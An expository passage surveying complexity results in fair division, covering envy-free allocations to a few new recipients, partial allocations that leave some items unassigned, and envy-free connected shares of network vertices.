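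When there are many new items but only a few agents may receive them, it helps more if the items come in few kinds. Suppose a firm with a thousand employees wants to distribute four kinds of new task among three recent recruits. Everyone else's bundle is fixed, so an ILP needs only 12 unknowns, and the thousand employees affect only the number of constraints. The problem is therefore FPT in the number of recipients plus the number of kinds. If the firm can also choose the three recipients, it can solve one program for each of the 166 million possible groups. This gives only an XP algorithm, and the W[1]-hardness result for few new items means there is probably no FPT one. Without a limit on the number of kinds or agent types, the problem is NP-hard even with two recipients and small values.

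### Leaving some items over

Ten people cannot share eleven identical laptops without envy, but they can if they leave one unassigned. In *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) allow some items to stay unassigned and replace Pareto-efficiency with a much weaker requirement, such as a minimum total value or a minimum number of items handed out.

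If every value is 0 or 1, polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether the agents can share out at least one item without envy. They can also find an envy-free division that gives every agent a value of at least t, for any t, if one exists. If a third value such as 2 is allowed, even deciding whether the agents can share out at least one item without envy is NP-hard.

When the items are plots of land or rooms in a building, each agent may also want a connected share. Ajaykrishnan E S and Lokshtanov (2025) study how to divide exactly p vertices of a network into connected shares without envy. The problem is hard even when parameterised by both p and the number of agents, and even if the network is a star and all the numbers are small. But if the agents will tolerate any fixed positive amount of envy, the problem can be solved efficiently for the natural parameters.
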